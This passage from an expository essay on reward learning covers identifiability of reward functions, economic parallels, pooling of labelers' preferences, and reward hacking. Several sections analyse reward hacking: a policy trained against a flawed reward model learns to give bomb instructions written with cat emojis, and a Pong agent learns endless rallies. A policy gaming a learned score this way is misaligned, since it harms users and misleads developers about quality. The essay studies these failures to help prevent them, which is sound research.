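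Potential shaping can also change which behavior is best when the discount changes. In the robot's trip, the extra 9 for entering the middle state and the penalty of 10 for leaving it cancel only at a discount of 0.9. At 0.5 they add up to $9 - 0.5 \times 10 = 4$, so the robot would go out of its way to pass through a state that nobody values. New starting states don't cause this problem. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds it trivial to guarantee transfer to new starting states, but impossible to guarantee it to new outcome probabilities or a new discount.

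The result about changed probabilities applies to data on people's choices of actions. It doesn't hold if the reward depends only on the state and the action, since there is then no reward to redistribute among outcomes, but that assumes people don't care about outcomes for their own sake. It also doesn't hold if the data include comparisons of outcomes. If the driver can say how much better a clear bridge is than a jammed one, the two reward functions no longer fit equally well. But people who label preference data for chatbots usually see only the text of two answers, not what would happen to someone who followed them. Their approval of a piece of medical advice may depend on how often they expect it to work, and a reward model fitted to that approval would score the advice as if it worked that often even for patients for whom it works less often.

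### The same result in economics

Economists reached much of this earlier in their work on dynamic discrete choice, the study of people who choose repeatedly, with each choice affecting the next. An example is a manager who decides when to replace a bus engine. One kind of inverse reinforcement learning attributes the randomness in these choices to a built-in preference for varied behaviour, while economists attribute it to unobserved influences. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models predict exactly the same choices under standard assumptions.

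Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 what these choices can identify. As Kang restates their result, two reward functions produce the same choices in a known environment with a known discount if and only if they differ by

$$r_1(s,a) - r_2(s,a) = \Phi(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s') \mid s,a\big]$$

for some potential $\Phi$. This is potential shaping again, with the signs reversed and the potential of the next state averaged over the possible outcomes. One direction is easy to see. The change shifts the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, and choices depend only on the differences between actions.

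Because the action's reward now includes the average, a change in the odds does harm even when the discount stays the same. Suppose an action leads to the middle state half the time. With a potential of 10, shaping adds $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 4.5$ to the action's reward. It also subtracts 10 when the agent leaves the middle state, an expected penalty of 4.5 after discounting. If the action starts to reach the middle state 90 per cent of the time, the expected penalty grows to 8.1 while the bonus stays at 4.5, so the action looks 3.6 points worse than it is.

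Economists usually solve this by choosing one action in every state, called the anchor, and setting its reward to zero. They can then calculate the other rewards. The ratio of two choice probabilities shows how much more one action is worth than another in the long run. Because the anchor has no immediate reward, its whole value comes from what follows. This gives one equation for each state, which is enough to find the value of every state. Subtracting the value of what follows from an action's long-run value leaves its reward.

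Kang calls this a normalization and not a restriction, since it doesn't limit which choices the model can represent. That is true in the environment that produced the data. If replacing an engine costs the same in every state, setting the cost to zero only shifts all rewards by a constant. But if the cost varies by state, setting it to zero everywhere selects the wrong reward function from the group, and its predictions can be wrong when the odds change. A user of the method therefore needs to know something about the anchor's payoff that the choices don't show.

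Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a machine-learning method from 2017, is designed to learn from the data which part of a fitted score is reward and which is potential. Kang finds that it succeeds only if the reward depends on the state alone, the outcome of every action is certain, the states are suitably connected, and training reaches its exact solution. Watching people in several environments can also narrow the ambiguity. However, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constructs a reward function that closely fits two experts in different environments but still leads to poor behaviour in a third.

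### How much can the wrong choice cost?

The test that Skalse and colleagues propose treats the data as sufficient if every remaining candidate is equivalent for the intended use, and as insufficient otherwise. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the test is hard to carry out in practice and ignores how large the differences between candidates are. They propose instead to calculate the worst loss that each decision could cause under any remaining candidate, and to choose the decision whose worst loss is smallest.

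Suppose the bridge has a 90 per cent chance of a jam, and only the two drivers' reward functions remain. An assistant that always recommends the bridge loses nothing if the driver doesn't mind jams, and 0.3 if the driver hates them. One that always recommends the tunnel loses 0.5 in the first case and nothing in the second. So the bridge is the safer recommendation. Recommending it at random five times out of eight is safer still, with an average loss of about 0.19 in either case. If 0.19 is too much, the developer has to find out more about the driver.

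Lazzati and Metelli point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary candidate and treat it as the truth. An assistant that picked the first function would recommend the bridge, and one that picked the second would recommend the tunnel. Neither would report how large the loss could be if it had picked the wrong function. But the calculation of that loss is only as reliable as the list of candidates. Without a limit on the size of the rewards, the worst loss in a changed environment could be enormous whatever the assistant did.

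### A different use for the same data

Even in an unchanged environment, a developer may later want something else from a reward function. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) considers judges who care about several things, such as a car's speed and its safety. When one drive is faster and the other is safer, a judge may call them incomparable, a label that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model cannot represent.

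Drago and colleagues fit a model with a separate score for each objective. They prove that comparisons always identify the sum of the scores, so a policy that gives every objective equal weight will be correct. With two objectives, the comparisons do not determine which score belongs to which objective, so a passenger who asks for more safety might get more speed until someone checks which score is which. With three or more, infinitely many mixtures of the objectives can fit the same comparisons. This ambiguity is a problem for a developer who wants to offer each passenger a different balance of objectives, though not for one who wants the same car for everybody.

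### Comparisons that nobody made

All the favourable results in the table assume that the data cover every relevant comparison, but real preference data cover very few of them. Rawat concludes that both the Bradley–Terry model and DPO identify differences in reward only for the comparisons that the data cover, and even then only up to normalizations such as a constant for each prompt.

Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt is harmless only if comparisons connect all the answers that the policy might give. Otherwise each unconnected group of answers can have its own constant, as in the earlier example of correct and long answers, and the data do not show which group is better. If people compare only two answers per prompt, every other answer is unconnected, and its score depends on how the network extrapolates.

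Rawat shows what can fill such a gap, again using the engine example. Here the rewards are known, and two algorithms estimate the long-run value of each action from a log of past decisions. The log contains 40 records each of keeping the engine at low mileage, replacing it at low mileage and keeping it at high mileage, but none of replacing it at high mileage. The true value of that missing action is 4.31, slightly more than the 4.08 for keeping the engine. One algorithm, fitted Q-iteration, estimates it at 0, its default when there is no data. The other, conservative Q-learning, is designed to lower its estimates for actions missing from the log, and it estimates −2.78. Both estimate the value of keeping the engine at about 2, so both would keep a high-mileage engine that should be replaced.

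## The view that predicting unseen choices is enough

Developers who train reward models want a score that leads to good answers, and they judge it by how well it predicts choices that weren't used in training. They seldom claim to have discovered what people value. On this view a reward model is a tool, and it doesn't matter whether labelers' minds contain anything like it.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of how it trained a family of chatbots, is a clear example. It treats the reward model's accuracy as one of the most important proxies for the chatbot's final quality, and says that improving the first should improve the second, all else being equal. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch of preference data for testing. On the helpfulness comparisons, the final helpfulness model was right only 63 per cent of the time overall, but 81 per cent when the labeler had called one answer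 significantly better and 55 per cent when the labeler saw a negligible difference or was unsure. *Llama 2* argues that the clear cases matter most, which is sensible because confusing two nearly equal answers does the chatbot little harm.

This view fits well with the previous view that some errors in a reward function are harmless. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) considers the case where data are too sparse to identify the true reward function, and instead bounds how much worse the trained policy can be than the best one.

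Holders of this view can also answer the worry about unfamiliar cases. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, says the KL penalty helps keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives the same reason, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the penalty as typical. If the policy leaves that range anyway, developers can collect comparisons between its new answers. Meta collected preferences on its latest chatbots' answers in weekly batches, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers from a newer chatbot.

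### Friedman's "as if" argument

Economists had a similar argument in the 1950s. Critics called economic theory unrealistic because business owners do not solve equations to find the most profitable price. Friedman (1953) replied in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* that the only way to tell whether a theory is realistic enough is to see whether its predictions are "good enough for the purpose in hand".

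His best-known example is an expert billiard player. We can predict the player's shots by supposing that the player instantly solves the formulas for the balls' paths. No player does this, but one whose shots were far from the formulas' answers would not be an expert. Firms likewise behave as if they maximised profits, because those that fell too far short would go out of business. A defender of reward models could say that labelers choose as if they gave each answer a score.

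Friedman knew that infinitely many hypotheses fit any finite evidence, and he required a theory to specify where it works. The formula for bodies falling in a vacuum predicts the fall of a ball from a roof very well but the fall of a feather very badly. He expected that treating cigarette firms as perfect competitors would give broadly correct predictions of how a tax would affect prices. Under wartime price controls, the same assumption implied that firms would make fewer cigarettes, but they made more.

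The philosopher Daniel Hausman (1992) objects in *Why Look Under the Hood?* that Friedman's conclusion does not follow even if prediction is all that matters. Someone buying a used car cares only about how it will drive. But a test drive covers a small part of the driving the car will do, so a mechanic who inspects the engine can still learn something useful, especially if the buyer plans to use the car in new conditions.

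Picchio argues in *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered* that Friedman's later work supports the objection. In the 1960s, economists relied on the Phillips curve, a correlation between high inflation and low unemployment. It had predicted well, and policymakers hoped to use it by expanding the money supply to create jobs. Friedman argued in 1968 that the gain would be temporary. Workers would accept the wages on offer until they noticed that prices had risen. They would then demand higher wages, and unemployment would return to its old level with inflation still high. Friedman reached this conclusion by asking what workers believed, although his 1953 essay had seemed to make their beliefs irrelevant as long as the curve predicted well.

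Training a policy against a reward model resembles what the policymakers tried to do. The reward model predicts well on answers that nobody selected for their high scores, but training then pushes the policy toward the answers that score highest. This makes Friedman's condition hard to meet, because the developer has to know whether the reward model works on answers the policy has not yet produced.

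### When a low error guarantees a good policy

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, examine mathematically when a good match to the data guarantees a good policy. They define a reward model's error as the average gap between its scores and the true rewards across the data, divided by the range of the true rewards. They measure policy regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst:

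$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) = \frac{\max J - J(\pi)}{\max J - \min J},$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the true reward that the policy earns on average. A data distribution, which is the mix of cases that the data come from, is safe for an error $\epsilon$ and a regret $L$ if every reward model with an error of at most $\epsilon$ leads to a policy with a regret below $L$.

Their positive result supports the engineers. If the data distribution gives every possible behaviour some chance of appearing, then for any $L$ above zero, a low enough error makes the distribution safe. As the average gap shrinks towards zero, the gap for every behaviour must shrink too, and eventually the reward model and the true reward function agree on what is best. The theorem assumes that a true reward function exists, but it requires no account of how labelers think.

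"Low enough" depends on the rarest behaviour, because a reward model can be very wrong about something rare without much effect on its average error. For a task with a single situation, their sufficient condition reduces to

$$\epsilon < \frac{D_{\min}\, L}{\sqrt{2}},$$

where $D_{\min}$ is the rarest behaviour's share of the data. This limit is close to the best possible, since it is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. If the rarest behaviour is one case in a million and the developer wants a regret below 0.1, the error must be below 0.00000007. A chatbot can give so many different answers that the rarest are much rarer than that.

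### One answer in a thousand

Lukas Fluri, in an online summary of the paper, describes a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Someone could write the dangerous answer in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space, and labelers will hardly ever see some of them. Suppose that the data for this prompt contain three kinds of answer, and that the reward model is wrong about only one:

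| Answer | Share of data | True reward | Learned score | Addition to average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 60% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Curt refusal | 39.9% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Instructions with cat emojis | 0.1% | 0 | 10 | 0.01 |

The average error is 0.01 points, or 0.25 per cent of the four-point range. Held-out accuracy also barely changes, because only about 1 in 500 randomly drawn pairs compares the instructions with a refusal. Yet a policy trained only to maximise the score will give the instructions every time, so its true reward is 0 and its regret is 1, the worst possible.

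The negative result of Fluri and colleagues generalises this. If some policy has a regret of at least $L$, and everything it does makes up less than a share $\epsilon$ of the data, then some reward model with an error of at most $\epsilon$ will lead to a policy with at least that much regret. In the example, overrating the instructions by slightly more than four points would put them on top while adding only about 0.1 per cent of the range to the average error. A developer would have a guarantee after showing that the error was below 0.1 per cent, but not after showing only that it was below 1 per cent.

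Adding more examples of the cat-emoji style would fix this gap. But if there are more than a hundred harmful styles that do not overlap, at least one of them must make up less than 1 per cent of any given dataset, so no data distribution is safe for an error of 1 per cent.

These theorems concern the worst reward model that the data allow, which training may not produce, so they do not show that failure is likely. A network that gives ordinary bomb instructions a low score will probably do the same when they contain emojis. Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and leaves open how many real failures have this cause. But if training avoids the bad reward models, it does so because of how networks generalise, which a held-out test on familiar answers does not measure.

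### How much does a penalty help?

A KL penalty improves matters in the example if it is strong enough. Suppose the policy starts out giving the three answers in the same proportions as the data. The formula for the best policy under the penalty then gives these results:

| Strength of penalty | Share of bomb instructions | Average true reward | Average learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 3.20 | 3.21 |
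| $\beta = 2$ | 2.6% | 3.51 | 3.77 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 38% | 2.37 | 6.19 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 99.6% | 0.01 | 9.98 |

With $\beta = 2$, training raises the average true reward but also makes the instructions 26 times as common. With $\beta = 1$, the policy is worse than it was before training. A developer who watched only the learned score would see it improve as the penalty weakened.

Fluri and colleagues also prove that training with a penalty produces a better policy than the starting one if the data cover everything, the error is low enough and the penalty leaves room for improvement. But for any fixed error and strength of penalty, a data distribution is unsafe if it contains the worst behaviour rarely enough. They prove a version of this second result for RLHF with the Bradley–Terry model and a KL penalty, where the data distribution is unsafe if, for every prompt, the starting model is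 very unlikely to give some bad answer. This condition is probably common, because a language model gives most of its probability to a tiny fraction of the possible answers.

The KL penalty is weak against rare answers because it grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. With $\beta = 2$, the instructions need a score of 16.8 to become as common as the polite refusal. If they started at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, they would need 30.6, which is less than double, but the effect on the average error would be about 550 times smaller. So the rarer a bad answer is, the easier it is for a reward model with a low average error to make the policy choose it.

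Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that the KL penalty is too weak and propose adding one based on the $\chi^2$ divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] - 1.$$

If a policy always gives an answer that had a starting probability of one in a thousand, the chi-squared divergence is 999 and the KL divergence is 6.9. At one in a million, they are 999,999 and 13.8. Under the paper's assumptions, the new method can learn a policy nearly as good as any that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. Ordinary methods need data that cover every policy that training might consider.

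Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation $r$ between the learned and true rewards on the starting policy's behaviour. In the example $r$ is high, at 0.95, yet maximising the learned score leads to the worst policy. They prove that the learned score minus a $\chi^2$ penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The penalty is the square root of the divergence multiplied by $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the learned scores under the starting policy. Always giving the instructions would raise the learned score by 6.8 points, but the penalty would be 9.9, so this policy would score worse than leaving the chatbot unchanged.

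This is the best theoretical case for a penalty, and it makes held-out prediction useful, since a reward model that predicts well on familiar answers should correlate with the true reward there. But *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same formula, which contains $r$, to set the strength of the penalty. A developer does not observe the true reward and so has to estimate or guess $r$. If the guess is too high, the penalty will be too weak.

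### Data that cover what the policy will do

Whether a reward model is accurate enough depends on the policy that will use it. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that a policy's average learned score differs from its average true reward by at most

$$\sqrt{1 + \chi^2(D_\pi \,\|\, D)} \;\times\; \sqrt{\text{mean squared error on } D},$$

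where $D$ is the distribution of the reward model's training data and $D_\pi$ is the distribution of the prompts and answers that arise when the policy is in use. In the example, the second factor is 0.32. For a policy that always refuses politely, the first factor is 1.3, so the score can be wrong by at most 0.41 points. For one that always gives the instructions, the first factor is 31.6 and the limit is 10 points, which is exactly how much the reward model overrates them. The same reward model is therefore reliable for judging the first policy and useless for judging the second.

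Theorists often assume that such factors stay small. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) calls this assumption natural because RLHF usually refines a strong model instead of teaching it entirely new abilities. The assumption is plausible for light training, but becomes less plausible the further developers push the policy towards high scores.

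Collecting new data makes the assumption easier to satisfy. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a system learning the video game Pong from comparisons collected only at the start sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. In the bomb example, 1,000 comparisons from the original data would include about two between the instructions and a refusal. After training with $\beta = 1$, 1,000 comparisons between the new policy's answers would include about 470, and refitting the reward model to them would soon correct the score.

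*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that repeating this process keeps the total regret below a fixed limit, however many rounds there are, if certain conditions hold. These conditions keep each answer's probability within a fixed factor of its starting value, so training never removes an answer from the data. New labels also cost money, and Huang and colleagues note that collecting them is impractical in many settings. The early rounds may produce harmful answers, which is acceptable in a laboratory but not in a product already in use.

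The view that predicting unseen choices is enough is right when the data cover the answers the optimised policy will give. A developer who relies on this view should test the reward model on people's choices between answers from the trained policy, and repeat the test whenever further training changes those answers. Even a perfect result would show only that the model predicts labelers' choices, including those that reflect their biases.

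## The view that there is no single human utility function to find

Most of the arguments so far have assumed that people have a reward function, even if their choices cannot fully reveal it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject that assumption. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which equates human values with preferences, represents preferences by a utility function (a number for every outcome), and builds AI systems to maximise one person's function or a combination of many people's. If they are right, the question of which reward function is the true one has no answer, because no such function exists.

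The view combines two claims that need separate arguments. One is that a single person may have no utility function, and the other is that a group may have none even if every member has one.

### Can one person lack a utility function?

Someone with a utility function either prefers one of any two options or finds them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without finding them equal. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary abroad would make the person prefer to move, yet many people would be as torn as before. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap and cite experiments in which people showed such gaps.

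A reward model cannot represent a gap in someone's preferences. Suppose the person has to choose anyway, and picks each country half the time, whether or not the move comes with the higher salary. The Bradley–Terry model must then give both versions of the move the same reward as staying. But the person would certainly choose the higher salary over the lower one, so the two versions cannot have the same reward. A comparison between staying and moving looks just like indifference on its own, but a developer could detect the gap by asking for all three comparisons.

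Reward functions also have trouble with values that extend over time. A reward function that depends only on the current situation and action cannot reward keeping a promise unless the description of the situation includes the promise. A utility function over whole histories avoids this problem, but it can fit any behaviour.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people evaluate their options by several values, such as honesty and kindness, weigh those values against each other as far as they can, and then decide. The weighing depends on the context, so people work out their preferences when they choose, and the same person may work them out differently on another day.

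### Preferences that the question creates

Psychologists have found many cases of this. In preference reversals, people choose one option over another but rate the rejected one higher. People also choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told that it has a 10 per cent mortality rate. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for similar instability in two datasets of the kind used in RLHF.

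One of these, PRISM, contains people's ratings of chatbot answers. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's scores for the same prompt and answer differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, where the person had no real opinion, and 14 as constructed preferences, where the person could reasonably have judged the answer in more than one way. The researchers selected these cases because the scores differed, so the proportions do not show how common either problem is.

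The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. It includes three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. People rated the two versions within 15 points of each other 71 per cent of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time. One annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

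When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6 per cent of the prompts. The verdicts therefore depend on which annotators the developer counts, but the new verdicts aren't necessarily better. The consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings on average, and someone who rates everything between 90 and 100 cannot be inconsistent by 15 points.

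Ratings may also be less stable than comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many RLHF judgements involve clear differences in quality, about which people probably have stable preferences. Their evidence is more worrying for value-laden questions. If a labeler's verdict on a political answer changes with the wording, comparisons collected in one wording will identify a reward function for that wording only, no matter how many there are.

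### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to align each AI system with standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit when it is unsure what a person wants, help someone facing a hard choice understand the options without pretending to know which is better, and refuse to harm others on the person's behalf.

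They argue that RLHF already works partly in this way. Labelers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than say what they would enjoy. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that can produce copyrighted short stories, while some of them also think it shouldn't produce them. A developer has to decide which of these judgements to collect.

This proposal makes the target easier to debate, because people can read a standard and object to it. But a system still has to learn what the standard means, usually from human judgements, which brings back the identification problem. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Even if each annotator applied the word with perfect consistency, a reward model fitted to their pooled choices would not match any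 of the three meanings.

### Three judges, three answers

For the claim about groups, assume that every judge has a complete and stable ranking. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, use an example that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century:

| Judge | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
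| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Any answer a developer picks will therefore lose a majority vote to some other answer.

Suppose the developer asks about all the pairs equally often, choosing a judge at random each time. Because Bradley–Terry scores cannot represent a circle, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that nobody minds which answer they get, although every judge has a favourite.

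If the data leave out one of the pairs, the model can fit the rest exactly, with a gap of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 points, in each remaining pair:

| Pairs in the data | Fitted order | Prediction for the missing pair | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C | A over C, 80% | 33% |
| B–C and C–A | B, C, A | B over A, 80% | 33% |
| C–A and A–B | C, A, B | C over B, 80% | 33% |

Each of these reward models would predict held-out choices from its own source as well as any model could. Yet they give the top score to three different options, even though the judges' preferences are the same throughout. The choice of pairs matters even when none is missing. If the developer asks about A and C half as often as about the other pairs, A scores a third of a point higher than C, and a policy trained without a penalty would always give A.

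Some methods don't use a single score. One is to find a policy that no other policy would beat in a vote. In the example, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. Pásztor and colleagues instead train a model to give a first answer and then, if the user asks for another, one that most people prefer to the last. In the example, every user sees their favourite within three tries, whereas three random draws would include it only 70 per cent of the time.

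The majority's favourite can also lose when preferences don't form a circle. Suppose that three judges out of five rank the answers A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival by three votes to two. But if the data cover all pairs equally, the Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest score, and predicts that people choose B over A 58 per cent of the time when only 40 per cent do. This happens because, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains, fitting the model works like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer a point for every rival each voter ranks below it. B isn't obviously the wrong answer, since two judges rank A last and none ranks B last. But the developer may not realise that fitting the model has decided between A and B.

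### Conflicts that depend on the representation

In these examples, every answer can have its own score. A real reward model computes scores from a representation, the list of features that its network extracts from each answer, which can create further problems. Rawat describes a proof by Ge and colleagues that, when the reward must be a weighted sum of features, a Bradley–Terry fit can rank one answer above another that every judge prefers.

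Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that the representation also determines which disagreements affect the fit. Suppose A is detailed but curt, B is brief and friendly, and C is detailed and friendly, and two-thirds majorities again prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the representation records only the amount of detail, A and C look identical and must get the same score. B loses to A and beats C, so on average it ties with detailed answers, and the circle disappears from the data as the model represents them. If the representation also records friendliness, the model can distinguish all three answers, and the circle reappears.

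They prove that a reward model's shortfall always splits into two such parts. Let $p$ be the share of people who choose the first answer in a pair, $p_\phi$ the average of that share over all pairs that the representation $\phi$ cannot tell apart, and $p_r$ the reward model's prediction. Then

$$\text{shortfall} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_\phi)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_\phi \,\|\, p_r)\big],$$

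where the shortfall is how far the average log-likelihood falls below that of a model that knows every $p$. The first term is the cost of blurring different answers together. The second is the cost of describing what remains with a single score. In the example, the best fit falls short by 0.057 on each pair of different answers under either representation. With the coarse one, the whole shortfall comes from blurring, and with the fine one it all comes from the circle. A developer who responded by building a better network would gain nothing.

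Dong and colleagues also measured both kinds of loss on joke ratings and sushi rankings. As the representation became more detailed, the loss from blurring fell and the loss from disagreement rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A more detailed representation never makes the best possible fit worse, because the extra detail can always be given no weight. The intermediate optimum therefore probably reflects how the researchers fitted the rewards, and it isn't a reason to prefer a coarse representation in general.

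### Pooling people with different tastes

A developer might accept that no score can satisfy every majority and aim instead for the answer with the highest average utility. Such an answer exists even when majority preferences form a cycle. If judge 1 values A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, and the other judges value their first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0, the totals are 5 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that an ordinary reward model can fail to identify this answer however much data it has.

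Suppose that 70 per cent of people like a new answer 1 point more than the old one, and 30 per cent like it 10 points less. On average the new answer is worse by 2.3 points. People in the first group choose it 73 per cent of the time and people in the second almost never do, so it wins 51.2 per cent of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model fits this figure exactly by scoring the new answer 0.05 points higher. If the minority liked it 100 points less, the average would be −29.3, but the share of choices would fall by only about 0.001 percentage points, so we can learn almost nothing about the strength of the dislike from choices between these two answers.

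The same thing happens when a model learns weights on features. Aouad and colleagues prove that, if the differences in features between answers follow a normal distribution, the fitted weights are proportional to a weighted average of people's own weights, in which each person counts in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p\,(1-p)\big],$$

where $p$ is the person's probability of choosing the first answer in a pair. This quantity is large for people whose choices are close to random and small for people with strong preferences. On a single pair, someone who chooses one answer 73 per cent of the time counts about 10 times as much as someone who chooses it 98 per cent of the time.

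Suppose half of a population gives correctness a weight of 2 and length a weight of −1, while the other half cares only about length, with a weight of 1. The average weights are 1 for correctness and 0 for length. But the first group has less influence on the fitted model because its preferences are stronger. The model therefore gives length about 23 per cent as much weight as correctness, and would favour longer answers even though the population, on average, places no value on length.

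With the sign estimator, the developer selects the reward function that ranks the chosen answer higher in as many comparisons as possible, instead of the one that maximises the likelihood. Aouad and colleagues prove that this recovers the order of the average utilities if tastes are symmetric about the average, so that for everyone who values an answer more than average, somebody else values it less than average by the same amount. Under symmetry, two answers with the same average utility each win half the time because the deviations cancel, and an answer with a higher average wins more than half the time.

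With enough data of the right kind, the sign estimator finds the correct direction in the example of correctness and length, where tastes are symmetric. Tastes are asymmetric in the example of the hated new answer, and the sign estimator makes the same mistake as the ordinary model because the new answer wins 51.2 per cent of the time. The symmetry assumption excludes cases where a small group objects intensely, which is where a developer may most want protection. The method also recovers only the order of the answers, or the relative weights of the features, not the size of the rewards.

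Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, each a language model prompted with a real person's survey answers. Their tastes were not exactly symmetric. The angle between the estimated weights and the true average weights was 63 degrees with the ordinary fit and 41 degrees with the sign estimator, which is still a large error. The sign estimator also reduced the share of answer pairs ranked the wrong way from about 12 to 8 per cent.

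*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pooled comparisons cannot identify the mix of preferences among people who differ. If half the population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Pooled comparisons therefore can't distinguish these two populations, although the best compromise, the answer everyone ranks second, is B in the first and A in the second.

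### From discovering a fact to estimating a quantity

Defenders of reward models can concede much of this, because an approximation may still be good enough for one kind of task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that a single score can be appropriate when people are willing to trade off their values, as they do when they buy groceries, plan a trip or ask for help with mathematics homework. They object to extending such a score to a person's whole life. So the first claim only limits where a developer should use a reward model.

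The answer to the second claim is to choose a rule for combining preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, take a weighted sum of individual utilities as their starting point:

$$U(y) = w_1 U_1(y) + w_2 U_2(y) + \dots + w_n U_n(y).$$

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group and all its members satisfy the axioms of expected utility and the group respects unanimous preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each person's utility is itself a weighted sum of known features. A developer can then estimate people's utilities separately before combining them, and can add other requirements, such as a limit on how much any group may lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider following the preferences of one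 person picked at random, which gives nobody a reason to lie about what they want.

Other rules do not require utilities. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) replaces the Bradley–Terry likelihood with formulas that approximate established voting rules. One favours the answer that wins the most head-to-head votes, and another favours the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual choices.

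Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how much weight each person's utility should get, and adding utilities requires a common unit. The Bradley–Terry model gets this unit from how consistently each person chooses. A careful labeler who picks the better answer 98 per cent of the time appears to care four times as much as a hurried one who picks it 73 per cent of the time, even if the choice matters equally to both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rightly say that comparing people's utilities needs a moral justification that utility theory does not provide.

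Once the developer has chosen a rule, identifying the reward function means estimating a defined quantity rather than discovering a fact about the human mind. A statistical office does something similar when it estimates inflation after deciding which goods to include and how to weight them. The definition has to specify whose preferences count, for which task, under what wording and with what weights. The estimate can still be wrong even when the model fits well, since the model that scored the hated answer higher reproduced people's choices exactly. In the example of the five judges, enough comparisons of every pair would identify the correct answer under either rule, which is A under majority rule and B under a Borda count, but no number of comparisons could show which rule is better.

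## Whether reward models that fit equally well hold the same values

Even after a developer has decided whose preferences a reward model should represent and how to combine them, two reward models might predict those people's choices equally well but score other answers differently. Experiments can show how much this happens. If models that fit the same choices nearly always agree on other answers, Roberts and Pashler's argument matters little in practice, no matter how many other functions could have fit those choices.

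Machine-learning researchers call the problem model multiplicity, a term *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) applies to models that perform similarly overall but behave differently. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) measured it in data used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The predictions of the best model and one only 1 per cent less accurate conflicted for more than 17 per cent of the people.

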